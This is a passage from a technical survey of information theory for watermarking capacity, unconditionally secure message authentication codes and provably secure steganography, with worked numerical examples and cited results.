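If the embedder may change a fraction d of n host bits, with d at most ½, no code can have a rate above h(d), however long it is. There are only about 2^(nh(d)) marked versions to choose from, and different messages need different versions. Barron and colleagues show that long codes approach this limit if the host bits are fair coin tosses. At d = 0.125 the limit is 0.544, so the Hamming code reaches 79% of it.

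The Hamming scheme offers no robustness. If an attacker flips one bit, its position number is added to the sum, so the decoder always gets a wrong message. To withstand noise, the codebook as a whole must also correct errors, as in the previous section.

Noise also separates the public from the private case. Suppose the embedder may change 12.5% of the bits and the channel then flips 10% at random. The private capacity is 0.253 bits per host bit, and the public capacity is 0.173. To get the public figure, the embedder concentrates its changes. It marks about 45% of the positions, where it changes 28% of the bits, and leaves the rest of the host alone. (The binary channel from Caire and Shamai in the previous section is the same problem with a limit of 30%.)

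### A game with two distortion limits

A pirate, unlike random noise, takes the watermark into account. *Information theoretic analysis of steganography* (O'Sullivan, Moulin and Ettinger, 1998) therefore formulated information hiding as a game between a hider and an attacker. Moulin and O'Sullivan developed this formulation into a theory of capacity in 2003.

The embedder moves first. It knows the host, the message and the secret key, and must choose its method without knowing which attack will follow. It may distort the host by at most D₁ on average. The attacker then sees the marked copy and knows the method and the host's statistics, but has neither the original host nor the key. It may distort the marked copy by at most D₂ on average, acting on each symbol separately with fixed probabilities. Finally, the decoder receives the damaged copy. It has the key and, in this version of the game,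 also knows the attack's probabilities.

The capacity is the value of the game,

C = max min [I(U;Y) − I(U;S)].

The maximum is over embedding strategies that satisfy D₁, and the minimum is over attacks that satisfy D₂ given that strategy. This is the public case; in the private case, I(X;Y|S) replaces the difference in brackets. The formula is Gel'fand and Pinsker's, except that an opponent picks the channel.

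The attacker's problem is one of lossy compression. The goal of lossy compression is to find a version of a signal that is close to the original and takes as few bits as possible to describe. The attacker likewise wants a version within D₂ of the marked copy that retains as little information as possible.

Suppose the host is a sequence of fair coin tosses and distortion is the fraction of bits changed. If the embedder treats zeros and ones alike, the attacker gains nothing by favouring either, so the best attack is to flip each bit with probability D₂. The game then has the same capacities as the noisy binary channel above. With D₁ = 0.125 and D₂ = 0.1, the capacities are 0.253 for private watermarking and 0.173 for public watermarking.

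All of this depends on the distortion measure. Chen and Wornell point out that a slight shift or other geometric change can cause a large squared error yet be hardly noticeable. They left robustness to scaling, rotation and cropping for future work.

### The Gaussian game

Suppose now that the host is Gaussian with variance σ² and that both limits apply to squared error. The embedder multiplies the host by a factor b and adds a Gaussian signal W, which is statistically independent of the host and carries the message:

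X = bS + W.

Amplifying the host uses (b − 1)²σ² of the permitted distortion, so W can have variance V = D₁ − (b − 1)²σ². The marked copy has power A = b²σ² + V.

The best attack shrinks the copy by the factor c = 1 − D₂/A and adds Gaussian noise of variance cD₂, which uses exactly the distortion D₂. A decoder that divides the result by c gets

W + bS + noise of variance D₂/c.

This is the dirty-paper channel. The embedder knows the interference bS, so by Costa's theorem the interference does not reduce the rate, which is ½ log(1 + cV/D₂). The capacity is the maximum of this rate over b, and it is the same whether or not the decoder has the host. If D₂ is at least (σ + √D₁)², the attacker can replace any marked copy with zeros and stay within the allowed distortion, so the capacity is zero.

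A small example, with σ² = D₁ = D₂ = 1, shows why b matters:

| | Host left at its own strength | Best embedder |
|---|---|---|
| Factor b | 1 | 1.25 |
| Variance V of the message signal | 1 | 0.9375 |
| Power A of the marked copy | 2 | 2.5 |
| Noise after rescaling, D₂/c | 2 | 1.67 |
| Rate in bits per sample | 0.292 | 0.322 |

The best embedder uses some of its permitted distortion to amplify the host, even though the host acts as interference. A stronger marked copy leaves the attacker less room to shrink it, and the resulting drop in noise outweighs the loss of signal. The effect is tiny when the host is much stronger than the permitted distortions. With σ² = 100, the best b is barely above 1 and the capacity is 0.496.

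Cohen and Lapidoth, in *The Gaussian Watermarking Game*, used this point to correct Moulin and O'Sullivan's first published value, which corresponds to b = 1. The earlier argument had paired the embedder with one fixed attack and checked that neither side could gain by changing its strategy. But the attack that suits A = 2 causes a distortion of 1.125 when A is 2.5, which exceeds the attacker's limit. Because the embedder's choice determines which attacks are permitted, the solution has to specify a permitted attack for every choice. Moulin and O'Sullivan's revised version agrees with Cohen and Lapidoth's higher value.

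An attacker who only adds noise, chosen without looking at the marked copy, does less damage. The capacity is then ½ log(1 + D₁/D₂), which is 0.5 in the example instead of 0.322. When both distortions are small compared with the host, the full game's capacity approaches the same value. Moulin and O'Sullivan showed that this limit also holds for non-Gaussian hosts with a smooth enough distribution.

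Among hosts of equal power, a Gaussian one is the easiest to watermark. Cohen and Lapidoth illustrate this with a host whose samples are all either +σ or −σ. The attacker rounds every marked sample to the nearer value. If D₁ = D₂, this always stays within the attacker's distortion limit, because rounding moves a sample no further than the embedder did. The embedder can get a signal through only by pushing samples across zero, which changes each by at least σ. If D₁ is 1% of σ², at most 1% of the samples can cross, and the rate is at most h(0.01) = 0.081. A Gaussian host of the same power would allow almost 0.5, because a Gaussian distribution has the highest entropy for its variance and so leaves the attacker with the most uncertainty about the original.

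### What if the attack is arbitrary?

So far the attacker has treated each symbol separately. Cohen and Lapidoth let the attacker use the whole marked block in any way, and they did not tell the decoder which attack to expect. In exchange, they required every block to meet both distortion limits. For Gaussian hosts the capacity does not change, and it is still the same for the public and private versions.

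Their scheme uses the key to draw a secret codebook of random vectors, all of the same length. Any attack on a marked block is equivalent to rescaling the block and adding a vector at right angles to it. An attacker who doesn't know the codebook can't aim the added vector at the codeword in use, so in a long block that vector is almost certain to be nearly at right angles to the codeword too. The attack therefore does no more harm than shrinking the block and adding Gaussian noise would. In the private version, the embedder and the decoder don't need a separate key, since they can derive their random choices from a part of the host that they withhold from the attacker.

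Proving that no scheme does better requires an attack that always stays within D₂. The power of the marked copy varies from block to block, so the attacker must adjust the shrinking factor. If the adjustment were exact, the decoder could infer each block's power, and the embedder could use it as an extra channel. The attacker avoids this by sorting blocks into a fixed number of power levels. A block's level then conveys only a fixed number of bits regardless of the block's length, which is negligible per symbol when blocks are long.

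The strict limit on the attacker is essential, because the capacity is zero if D₂ applies only on average. Suppose that marked copies have an average power of 101 and D₂ is 1. With probability 1/101, the attacker replaces the entire copy with zeros, and otherwise changes nothing. The average distortion is then 101/101 = 1, which meets the limit. A decoder that receives only zeros has to guess the message, and with two or more equally likely messages it is wrong at least half the time. The error probability therefore can't fall below about 0.5%, however long the block or short the message, but the definition of capacity requires it to tend to zero.

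Moulin and O'Sullivan also limited distortion on average, but they found positive capacities. Their attacker has to treat each symbol separately, so by the law of large numbers nearly every long block suffers close to the average distortion, and the attacker cannot destroy a few copies and spare the rest. The zero capacity is also largely due to the strict definition of capacity, because in the example 100 copies out of 101 keep their mark intact.

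Anelia Somekh-Baruch and Neri Merhav extended the analysis of arbitrary attacks to hosts and marked signals with finite alphabets, for both private and public watermarking. With strict limits, the capacities were again those of the game with symbol-by-symbol attacks. For the private version they also studied the *error exponent*, the number E for which the error probability falls roughly as 2^(−nE) as the block length n grows.

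Moulin and Wang derived such exponents for the harder cases, where the decoder has only partial knowledge of the host or none. Ordinary binning did not achieve them. Their code instead uses a stack of codeword arrays of different sizes and picks one according to how often each symbol occurs in the host. The decoder compensates for the different sizes with a penalty that depends on the array.

They also found that an attacker with arbitrary memory and a strict limit is easier to resist than one who acts symbol by symbol and meets the same limit only on average. An attacker who flips each of 1,000 bits with probability 0.1 will occasionally flip 130 of them, and such rare events can account for most of the error probability in long blocks. A strict limit of 100 flips prevents them. Memory doesn't help the attacker, because the key can specify a secret random reordering of the symbols.

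### The assumptions behind the theorems

The capacity results for watermarking rest on the following assumptions:

- The host signal exists before embedding begins, and the embedder knows all of it.
- The host comes from a known probability distribution, usually with independent symbols, and is independent of the message.
- The embedder may alter the host, up to a distortion limit that averages the changes over the symbols.
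- The attacker faces a similar limit. The damaged copy has as many symbols as the marked one, in the same order.
- The attacker knows the method and the statistics of the host, but not the original host or the key.
- The embedder and the decoder share a key that is independent of the message and can be as long as they need. The analysis covers a single block, so the attacker has no earlier blocks marked with the same key.
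- A mark is always present. The decoder has to find out which of many equally likely messages it carries.
- In Moulin and O'Sullivan's game the decoder knows the statistics of the attack. In Cohen and Lapidoth's it does not.
- Blocks may be as long as necessary, and neither the embedder nor the decoder faces a limit on computation or on the size of the codebook.

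## What do authentication codes guarantee, and what do they cost in key?

Authentication theory computes how small an opponent's chance of passing off a false message can be, even if the opponent has unlimited computing power, whereas watermarking theory computes a capacity. This minimum chance depends on how much secret key the sender and receiver share. Halving it requires at least two more bits of key, and each message they authenticate uses up some of the key.

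### Impersonation and substitution

The sender and receiver share a secret key K, chosen at random. The sender uses K to turn a message M into a codeword C. Under each key only some codewords are valid, and the receiver rejects the rest. The opponent controls the channel between sender and receiver but doesn't know the key.

Usually the codeword is the message followed by a *tag*, a short value computed from the message and the key. Ostrev points out in *An introduction to the theory of unconditionally secure message authentication* that this format loses no generality if the message need not be secret, because the codeword of any other scheme can serve as the tag.

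Let P_I be the probability that the best impersonation succeeds, and P_S the probability that the best substitution does. Simmons counts a substitution as successful only if the receiver ends up with the wrong message, so swapping one codeword for another with the same meaning does not count.

Protection against one attack can come at the expense of the other. Laur (2009), in *Message Authentication*, shows this with codes that have four equally likely keys and a one-bit message:

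| Tag under key | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code A, message "no" | a | b | c | d |
| Code A, message "yes" | a | b | c | d |
| Code B, message "no" | a | a | b | b |
| Code B, message "yes" | a | b | a | b |

With code A, an impersonator guesses the right tag one time in four, but anyone who sees a genuine "no" can attach its tag to a "yes" and always succeed. With code B, an impersonator succeeds half the time. An attacker who sees a "no" with tag a knows the key is 0 or 1, but "yes" has a different tag under each, so a substitution also succeeds half the time.

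An opponent's chance of success can also depend on whether they know the message. Simmons compares two codes, each with four keys and four codewords. A given key allows the same two codewords in both codes, but a codeword's meaning depends on the key only in the second. An opponent who sees a codeword without knowing the message succeeds half the time against either code. Against the second code, an opponent who also knows the message can work out the key and always succeed. The casino manager, who knows the day's takings, is in this position.

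### Simmons's bounds

A simple way to impersonate the sender is to draw a key and a message at random, just as the sender and the receiver would, and transmit the resulting codeword. This forgery has the same distribution as a genuine codeword, but it is independent of the real key. It succeeds with probability

Σ p(c) p(k),

where the sum is over all pairs of a codeword c and a key k that can occur together. The same sum is the average, over genuine pairs, of p(c)p(k)/p(c,k). By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so

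log P_I ≥ Σ p(c,k) log [p(c)p(k)/p(c,k)] = −I(C;K).

Hence P_I ≥ 2^(−I(C;K)), so a codeword must carry information about the key to make impersonation unlikely to succeed. Simmons also expressed this bound in terms of redundancy. If each key gives each message exactly one codeword, I(C;K) equals H(C) − H(M), the amount by which the codeword's entropy exceeds the message's.

For a substitution, the opponent can look at the genuine codeword, pick the most probable key, and encode a different message with it. If the guess is right, the forgery succeeds. Entropy is the average of −log p, which can't be smaller than the smallest value of −log p, so the most probable key has a probability of at least 2 to the power of minus the entropy. Averaging over all codewords, again with Jensen's inequality, gives

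P_S ≥ 2^(−H(K|C)).

The two exponents add up to H(K), the entropy of the whole key. Multiplying the bounds therefore gives P_I × P_S ≥ 2^(−H(K)), so the better of the two attacks succeeds with probability at least 2^(−H(K)/2). If there are N possible keys, this is at least 1/√N. Simmons credits this square-root bound to *Codes Which Detect Deception*, which proved it under slightly narrower conditions.

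Limiting the opponent's chance of success to one in a million, or about 2^(−20), therefore takes at least 40 bits of key. Maurer (1999), in *Information-Theoretic Cryptography*, describes half of the key as protecting against each attack. The division is necessary because the opponent also learns whatever the codeword reveals about the key to convince the receiver. But *Authentication over Noisy Channels* (2008) proves that on a suitable noisy channel the whole key can protect against both attacks at once, which lowers the opponent's chance to 2^(−H(K)).

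The bounds do not depend on how hard the message is to guess. An opponent may guess a yes-or-no message correctly half the time, but with a long enough key the sender can make the opponent's chance of producing a valid codeword for it as small as desired.

### A code with 10,201 keys

Let the message m be a number from 0 to 100, and let the key consist of two such numbers, a and b. The tag is

t = am + b (mod 101).

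Suppose a = 37 and b = 58. To authenticate the message 20, the sender computes 37 × 20 + 58 = 798 and divides by 101, which leaves a remainder of 91. The sender transmits the message 20 with the tag 91.

There are 101² = 10,201 keys. For any message, b makes all tags equally likely, so an impersonator succeeds with probability 1/101. An opponent who has seen the pair (20, 91) is left with 101 possible keys, one for each value of a. To replace the message with 21, the opponent needs the tag 91 + a, and every value of a is still equally likely, so this attack also succeeds with probability 1/101, the smallest value that the square-root bound allows.

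The modulus has to be prime. If it were 100 instead of 101, an opponent who changed the message by 50 would have to add 50a to the tag. Modulo 100, that is 0 for even a and 50 for odd a, so the forgery would succeed half the time.

If the sender uses the same key for two messages, the code fails completely. The message 21 has the tag 27. An opponent who sees both messages and their tags can subtract the tags to find a = 27 − 91 = −64, which is 37 modulo 101. Then b = 91 − 20 × 37, which is 58 modulo 101. The opponent has the whole key and can authenticate any message.

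Geometrically, each key is a line, and each message with its tag is a point on that line. Each point lies on 101 of these lines, but two points determine a single line and therefore the key. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2015) prove in *Artificial-Noise-Aided Message Authentication Codes with Information-Theoretic Security* that for any code of this type that meets the square-root bound exactly, two different messages with their tags also reveal the key.

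### More messages and longer messages

Suppose that the sender authenticates n messages with one key. Before the i-th codeword appears, an opponent who has seen the earlier ones can impersonate the sender with a probability of at least 2 to the power −I(Cᵢ;K|C₁…Cᵢ₋₁). After the last one, the opponent can guess the key with a probability of at least 2^(−H(K|C₁…Cₙ)). These n + 1 exponents again add up to H(K), so at least one of them is no larger than H(K)/(n + 1). Some attack therefore succeeds with a probability of at least

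2^(−H(K)/(n+1)).

For a 128-bit key, the bound is 2^(−64) with one message, 2^(−32) with three, and ½ with 127. Maurer notes that polynomials can meet this bound if the messages are short. For two messages, the tag of a message m could be am² + bm + c modulo 101, where the key is the three numbers a, b and c. Each additional message requires one more coefficient.

Long messages raise a separate problem, because the key of the affine code is twice as long as the message. Laur describes a code that avoids this. The sender cuts the message into blocks m₁, m₂, …, m_ℓ and computes

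t = m₁a + m₂a² + … + m_ℓa^ℓ + b.

An opponent who replaces the message must guess how much the tag changes. The change is a polynomial in a of degree at most ℓ, and it takes any particular value for at most ℓ choices of a. With arithmetic modulo 101, a substitution therefore succeeds with probability at most ℓ/101, which is a poor guarantee for a message of 50 blocks. If the blocks and the arithmetic are 128-bit instead, a 16-megabyte message has about a million blocks, and the limit is 2^(−108). The key is still two blocks, or 256 bits.

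Ostrev shows that limiting the success probability of both attacks to 2^(−64) requires a key of at least 128 bits, and that 158 bits are enough for a one-megabyte message. Ostrev proves this second result by filling a table of tags at random and showing that at least one such table works, which does not supply a practical code. Ostrev also proves that if communication is one-way, the key must grow, but only in proportion to the logarithm of the message length. If the sender and receiver can exchange several messages to authenticate one, the key does not need to grow with the message length.

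### A fresh pad for each tag

In the polynomial code, the part that depends on a is a *universal hash*, which means that for any two different messages, an opponent who doesn't know a has little chance of guessing the difference between their hash values. The number b is a *pad*, a random value that hides the hash. Wegman and Carter, in *New hash functions and their use in authentication and set equality* (1981), showed how to authenticate many messages by keeping the same hash key and changing only the pad.

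Suppose a stays at 37 and the pads for the first two messages are 58 and 12. If the messages are 20 and 21, the tags are 91 and 82. The opponent has two equations, 20a + b₁ = 91 and 21a + b₂ = 82, with three unknowns. Exactly one pair of pads fits each possible a, so the opponent learns nothing about a from the tags. To replace the second message, the opponent has to change its tag by a times the difference between the old and new messages, and still succeeds only one time in 101. The same holds after any number of messages, provided the sender numbers them so that the receiver knows which pad to use.

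Authenticating n messages in this way takes n + 1 secret numbers, the minimum the bound allows for n messages. Separate affine keys would take 2n. The saving is larger for long messages, because each pad only has to be as long as the tag. A million messages with 128-bit tags still use 16 megabytes of pad, which the sender and receiver must share in advance and never reuse. In the earlier example, using one pad for two messages revealed that a = 37.

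### Computational message authentication codes

The sender and receiver usually generate the pads from a short key using a *pseudorandom function*, a keyed function whose outputs no feasible computation can distinguish from random values. The pad for message number i is F(i), where F is the function their key selects, so they can authenticate a very large number of messages before they need a new key.

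With truly random pads, the opponent's chance of success has a known limit. An opponent with limited computing time can't do noticeably better when the pads come from F. Otherwise, someone could test whether a set of values came from F or from a random source by using them as pads and seeing how often this opponent succeeds, and by assumption no feasible test can tell the two apart.

A pseudorandom function can also produce the tag directly from the message. If the sender and receiver shared a truly random table with a tag for every possible message, each attack would succeed with probability 1/T, where T is the number of possible tags. But with 32-bit messages and 64-bit tags, the table would take up 34 gigabytes. With a pseudorandom function, they need to share only a short key. Laur shows that this raises the opponent's chance of success by at most ε, the largest advantage any feasible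 test can have in telling the function from a random one. In *Bucket Hashing and its Application to Fast Message Authentication*, Rogaway points out that Wegman and Carter's approach can be faster than running a cryptographic function over the whole message, because a simple universal hash processes the message and only its short output needs cryptographic protection.

The security definition for these codes is stricter than Simmons's in one respect, because the opponent may choose many messages and obtain their tags before trying to produce a valid tag for any new message. But the definition also limits the opponent's computing time, since an opponent without that limit could try every key. Wu and colleagues describe a mobile-phone standard with 128-bit keys and 64-bit tags, where three known tags would almost certainly be enough to identify the right key. Maurer observes that every practical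 system of this kind relies on an unproven assumption about how hard some computation is.

Researchers are still developing authentication codes that don't rely on a problem being hard to compute. Liu and Mahdavifar (2026), in *Code-Based Message Authentication with Statistical Guarantees via Coordinate Selection and Masking*, present such codes as a complement to post-quantum cryptography, which depends on problems thought to be hard even for quantum computers. Their method reuses the error-correcting encoders already built into communication equipment. The sender encodes the message as a block of n bits, reads the bits at secret positions, and masks them with a fresh pad to form the tag.

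An opponent who replaces the message has to predict which of the selected bits will change. In one version, the key picks each position independently. If the blocks for any two messages differ in exactly half their positions, each bit of the tag changes with probability 1/2, and an opponent succeeds against a 64-bit tag with probability 2^(−64). If two blocks differ in 55% of their positions, the probability rises to 0.55^64, or about 2^(−55). If they differ in every position, the opponent can flip every bit of the tag and always succeed.

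The exact balance limits messages to log n bits, which is 10 bits for a block of 1,024, so codes for longer messages must be somewhat unbalanced. Selecting and masking 64 positions in a block of that size takes 704 bits of key, compared with a theoretical minimum of 128.

### Authentication as a hypothesis test

Maurer (2000), in *Authentication theory and hypothesis testing*, derived the bounds by treating the receiver's decision as a hypothesis test. The receiver has a codeword and a key and must decide between H₀, that the sender produced the codeword, and H₁, that an opponent did. A type I error is rejecting a genuine message, and a type II error is accepting a forgery.

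If H₀ is true, the codeword and the key follow their joint distribution p(c,k). If H₁ is true and the opponent has used the random-key attack from the derivation above, they follow p(c)p(k). Each has the same distribution on its own in both cases, so the receiver can test only whether the two are dependent.

The relative entropy between the joint distribution and the product is I(C;K). The receiver's decision reduces the codeword and the key to a single bit, accept or reject, and no processing of data can increase relative entropy. If the receiver rejects genuine messages with probability α and accepts forgeries with probability β, then

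(1 − α) log [(1 − α)/β] + α log [α/(1 − β)] ≤ I(C;K).

If the receiver never rejects a genuine message, α is zero and the inequality becomes Simmons's bound, β ≥ 2^(−I(C;K)). Applying the same argument to what remains unknown after earlier codewords gives the bounds for later messages. Maurer also treated opponents with more ambitious goals, such as knowing or even choosing the message that the receiver will read.

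The inequality also shows that a receiver can gain little by rejecting some genuine messages. For the affine code, I(C;K) is log 101, or 6.66 bits, so with α = 0.01 the bound on β falls only from 1/101 to about 1/112. The affine code doesn't achieve even this reduction. Its likelihood ratio is 101 for every valid codeword and 0 for every other, so the receiver has no reason to doubt one valid codeword more than another. Rejecting 1% of valid codewords at random lowers β only to about 1/102.

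Wu and colleagues also accept some false rejections, but they do so to slow the loss of key. Their sender adds random noise to each tag, and their receiver accepts a tag if it correlates strongly enough with the expected one. The opponent then in effect receives the key over a noisy channel, whose capacity limits how fast the key leaks. If the capacity is 0.1 bits per tag bit, a 64-bit tag reveals at most 6.4 bits of a 128-bit key. An opponent then needs at least 20 tags to learn the whole key, compared with two without noise.

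A watermark detector also tests for dependence between what it receives and a key, although it takes independence as H₀.

### Exact messages, open tags and mutual trust

All of these codes authenticate an exact message. If the sender transmits 20 with its tag and an accident changes the 20 to 21, the affine code rejects the result unless a is zero. The codes aren't designed to let the receiver distinguish accidental changes from fraud. This suits a payment order, but a text that someone has reformatted or lightly corrected would fail the test, so authenticating text that people edit requires a different kind of code.

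The tag is also visible, and anyone can delete it. This does no harm if the sender and receiver have agreed that every genuine message carries a tag, since the receiver will reject a message without one. But the tag can't help a reader who finds a text with its tag removed and wants to know where it came from. A valid tag also doesn't show that a message is new. An opponent can record a genuine codeword and resend it later, and the definition of substitution does not cover this case, so Laur recommends numbering the messages.

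Finally, Simmons assumes that the sender and the receiver trust each other. They hold the same key, so the receiver can produce any codeword that the sender can. A receiver who gets a valid tag knows that it came from the sender, but cannot prove this to a judge, because the sender can disown a genuine message by claiming that the receiver forged it. Settling such disputes requires a digital signature, which only the signer can produce, using a secret key, and anyone can check with a public key. Bernstein (2003), in *Protecting Communications Against Forgery*, treats signatures separately from shared-key authentication.

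## When can a hidden message not be noticed at all?

An authentication tag is visible, but it can hide a second message. Simmons noticed this while working on ways to verify a ban on nuclear tests. Monitoring equipment would send authenticated reports, and the host country would decrypt each one to check that it contained only the agreed data. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) describes how to defeat this check. Suppose every report has two valid ciphertexts. The host country decrypts either one to the same report and finds nothing wrong, but an accomplice who knows that one ciphertext stands for 0 and the other for 1 receives an extra bit. Authentication becomes one bit weaker, because a forger now has twice as many valid ciphertexts to hit.

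Simmons illustrated this channel with the prisoners' problem. A warden carries the prisoners' letters, hoping to pass off a forgery as genuine, and the prisoners agree to this only if they may authenticate their letters. Later researchers mostly drop the forgery and ask only whether the warden can tell that a letter contains a hidden message.

### The warden's test

Cachin treats the warden's task as a hypothesis test. Let P be the distribution of innocent letters, and Q the distribution of letters with a hidden message, as they appear to someone without the key. The system is ε-secure if D(P‖Q) ≤ ε.

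Suppose the warden must never accuse an innocent prisoner. The set A of letters that the warden lets through then has to include every letter an innocent prisoner might write. The warden misses a hidden message whenever the letter that carries it falls in A, which happens with probability β = Q(A). Summing over the letters that innocent prisoners might write, Jensen's inequality gives

D(P‖Q) = −Σ P(x) log [Q(x)/P(x)] ≥ −log Σ Q(x) ≥ −log β.

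Hence β ≥ 2^(−ε). If ε is 0.01, the warden misses at least 99.3% of hidden messages. Tolerating some false alarms helps only a little, since a warden who accuses 5% of innocent prisoners catches at most about 8% of guilty ones. This limit follows from the general inequality, which Maurer used for authentication codes with I(C;K) in place of ε.

If ε = 0, the system is *perfectly secure*. P and Q are then identical, so a letter gives the warden no evidence about whether it contains a hidden message, however much computing power the warden has.

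This standard of quality differs from the one in watermarking, as an example of Cachin's shows. Innocent messages are strings of 1,000 random bits with an even number of ones. The sender replaces the first bit with an encrypted message bit, then sets the last bit so that the number of ones is odd. This always changes exactly one bit, yet the warden can catch every hidden message by counting ones. If innocent messages are instead 1,000 random bits with no parity rule, the sender can replace the whole string with a message encrypted with a one-time pad, a random key as long as the message. About half the bits then differ from the original, but the warden cannot detect the hidden message.

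The warden never sees the original and can only judge whether the letter is of a kind the prisoners would send anyway. To escape notice, a hidden message must therefore leave the distribution of letters unchanged. Distortion measures closeness to one particular original, which is neither necessary nor sufficient, so the parity scheme's low distortion doesn't make it undetectable and the one-time pad's high distortion doesn't give it away.

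Cachin cautions that no real warden would let prisoners exchange random bits. The guarantee depends on how accurate the assumption is about what innocent letters look like.

### Hiding a bit in a choice

Suppose a prisoner ends letters with "Yours" 40% of the time, "Love" 10%, "Best wishes" 30% and "Take care" 20%. The first two phrases form group 0 and the last two form group 1, so each group has a total probability of one half. To hide a bit, the sender adds a secret key bit to it modulo 2, then picks a phrase from the group with that number in the usual proportions. Within group 0, the sender picks "Yours" with probability 0.8. The key bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so whatever the message, "Yours" appears with probability ½ × 0.8 = 0.4, as before. The receiver recovers the hidden bit by subtracting the key bit from the phrase's group number modulo 2.

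Real probabilities seldom divide into two equal groups. If the groups have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, the relative entropy is 0.0072 bits per letter. For a single letter, the probability of a miss is still guaranteed to be at least 99.5%. Over 1,000 independent letters, the relative entropy adds up to 7.2 bits, and the guaranteed minimum falls to 0.7%.

For long sequences, Cachin measured security by the average relative entropy per symbol. Wang and Moulin (2008), in *Perfectly Secure Steganography*, object that this average can approach zero while the total grows without limit, so the warden eventually becomes almost certain to be right. They therefore require P and Q to be identical for the whole block.

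For some sources, the sender can hide a message undetectably without knowing the symbols' probabilities. If successive symbols are independent, "ab" is exactly as likely as "ba", whatever the probabilities of a and b. The order of two unequal symbols can therefore carry one bit of an encrypted message. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) presents perfectly secure systems that require no knowledge of the distribution, both for independent symbols and for sources in which each symbol depends on a fixed number of earlier ones. As blocks get longer, the number of hidden bits per symbol approaches the source's entropy.

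### Drawing letters until one fits

Personal letters follow no such simple model. In *Provably Secure Steganography*, Hopper, Langford and von Ahn (2002) assume only that the sender can sample plausible next letters given the correspondence so far, and they limit the warden's computing time. In their definition, the warden may also sample letters and choose the messages to be hidden. The warden then receives either letters that hide those messages or ordinary letters, and the system is secure if no feasible computation can tell which with noticeably better odds than guessing. They prove that secure systems exist if and only if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert.

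Their method uses a pseudorandom function, with a key the sender and receiver share, to turn a letter and its serial number into a single bit. To send a 1, the sender drafts a letter and computes its bit. If the bit is 1, the sender sends the letter, and otherwise drafts another. This is called *rejection sampling*. The receiver computes the bit of each letter that arrives.

The function's bits look random to the warden, but that isn't enough to make the scheme safe. Dedić, Itkis and colleagues (2008), in *Upper and Lower Bounds on Black-Box Steganography*, report that the security analysis in the original conference paper was flawed. To see what can go wrong, suppose there are three possible letters, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the function gives each a random bit. One time in eight, only the most common letter has the right bit, so the sender always chooses it. Three times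 in eight, it has the wrong bit while another letter has the right one, so the sender never chooses it. Averaged over all cases, its probability falls from 0.4 to 0.368. In 10,000 letters, the warden would count about 3,680 copies instead of 4,000, with a standard deviation of less than 50.

The sender can fix this by stopping at the second draft and sending it whatever its bit. A letter of probability p is then sent as the first draft with probability p/2. It is also sent as the second draft with probability p/2, because the second draft does not depend on why the sender rejected the first. The total is p, so the distribution is exactly right. But the hidden bit is wrong at least a quarter of the time, so the sender needs an error-correcting code that uses about five letters or more for each bit of the message.

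*Efficient Steganography with Provable Security Guarantees* (2009) relates how often this two-draft version succeeds to the source's *min-entropy*, which is −log of the probability of the most likely letter. If one letter is nearly certain, the second draft will usually repeat the first and give the same wrong bit. Hopper and colleagues require a min-entropy of more than 1 bit, which means every letter must have a probability below one half.

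The number of drafts a sender needs grows exponentially with the number of bits hidden in each letter. Dedić and colleagues give a secure system that hides w bits per letter by drawing about 2^w drafts, and fails with probability 2^(w−h) if the min-entropy is h. With h = 20, hiding 10 bits takes about 1,000 drafts and fails about once in 1,000 letters. They also prove that if the sender can only sample, any almost perfectly secure and reliable system needs at least about 2^w/5.4 drafts, which is 190 for 10 bits and 190,000 for 20. The number of drafts depends on w rather than h, but h limits how many bits a letter can reliably hide. When h is too small, the sender can treat several letters as a single draw, which adds up their min-entropies.

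The drafts must also be independent and all start from the same history. Hopper and colleagues call this requirement the weakest point of their constructions. A person who has just written one letter can't write the next as if the first had never existed, and a warden could exploit the difference.

They also consider a warden who alters letters. No system can work if the warden replaces every letter with a new innocent one, so they limit how much an altered letter may differ from the one sent. If both prisoners can run the same sampling program, the key can select one letter to stand for 0 and another for 1. The receiver then checks which of the two the altered letter could have come from. Repeating the bit in several letters makes mistakes rare.

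### The capacity of perfect security

Wang and Moulin point out that the sender is often not free to choose what to send, as we have assumed so far. An organisation that secretly marks copies of a confidential document to trace leaks must start from that document and keep each marked copy usable. Hiding the message must then both keep distortion within a limit and leave the distribution unchanged.

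Their model is the watermarking game of Moulin and O'Sullivan with an additional constraint. For a host S of independent symbols with a known distribution, the capacity is

C = max min [I(U;Y) − I(U;S)], subject to p_X = p_S.

The maximum is now taken only over embedding strategies that give each marked symbol X the same distribution as a host symbol, so the capacity is either lower or unchanged.

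If the warden reads the letters but does not alter them, the best choice is U = X and the formula reduces to the maximum of H(X|S). Suppose 10% of the bits in a binary host are ones and the embedder may change 5% of the bits. If it need not preserve the share of ones, its best strategy is to flip every bit with probability 0.05, which gives a capacity of h(0.05) = 0.286 bits per symbol. But this raises the share of ones to 14%, which a warden would soon notice. To keep the share at 10%, the embedder must remove as many ones as it adds, so it flips a quarter of the ones and one in 36 of the zeros, and the capacity falls to 0.246. With no limit on distortion, the embedder can ignore the host and generate a new sequence with the right statistics, which raises the capacity to H(S), here 0.469 bits.

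When the host is a sequence of fair coin tosses and distortion is the fraction of bits changed, requiring perfect security does not reduce capacity. The best watermarking strategy already produces fair coin tosses, so the earlier capacity of 0.173, for an embedder who changes 12.5% of the bits and an attacker who changes 10%, applies here too. The Hamming scheme that hid three bits in seven is also perfectly secure on such a host if the message is encrypted.

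The constraint applies only to single symbols, but the warden sees the whole block. Wang and Moulin fix this with a secret shuffle. They start with a code that doesn't change how often each symbol occurs. The sender shuffles the host, embeds the message, and reverses the shuffle. All arrangements with the same symbol counts are then equally likely, as they are in an innocent block of independent symbols. For a block of 1,000 symbols, choosing the shuffle takes about 8,500 bits of key, far more than a binary block of that length could hide. For fair coin tosses, they give a code that needs at most one bit of key per symbol.

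### The square-root law

Nobody knows the exact distribution of photographs or sound recordings, so in practice hidden messages leave some statistical trace. In that case, the amount one can safely hide in n symbols grows only in proportion to √n.

Suppose that 40% of a host's bits are ones and that the sender overwrites m of them, at secret positions, with encrypted message bits, half of which are ones. This adds 0.1m ones on average. In an innocent host of a million bits, the number of ones has a standard deviation of 490. A message of 1,000 bits adds 100 ones, too few to stand out from the natural variation, but a message of 20,000 bits adds 2,000, enough to reveal that a message is present. If the host is 100 times as large, at 100 million bits, the standard deviation is only ten times as large, at 4,900, so the message can be only ten times as long, at 10,000 bits, for the same risk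 of detection.

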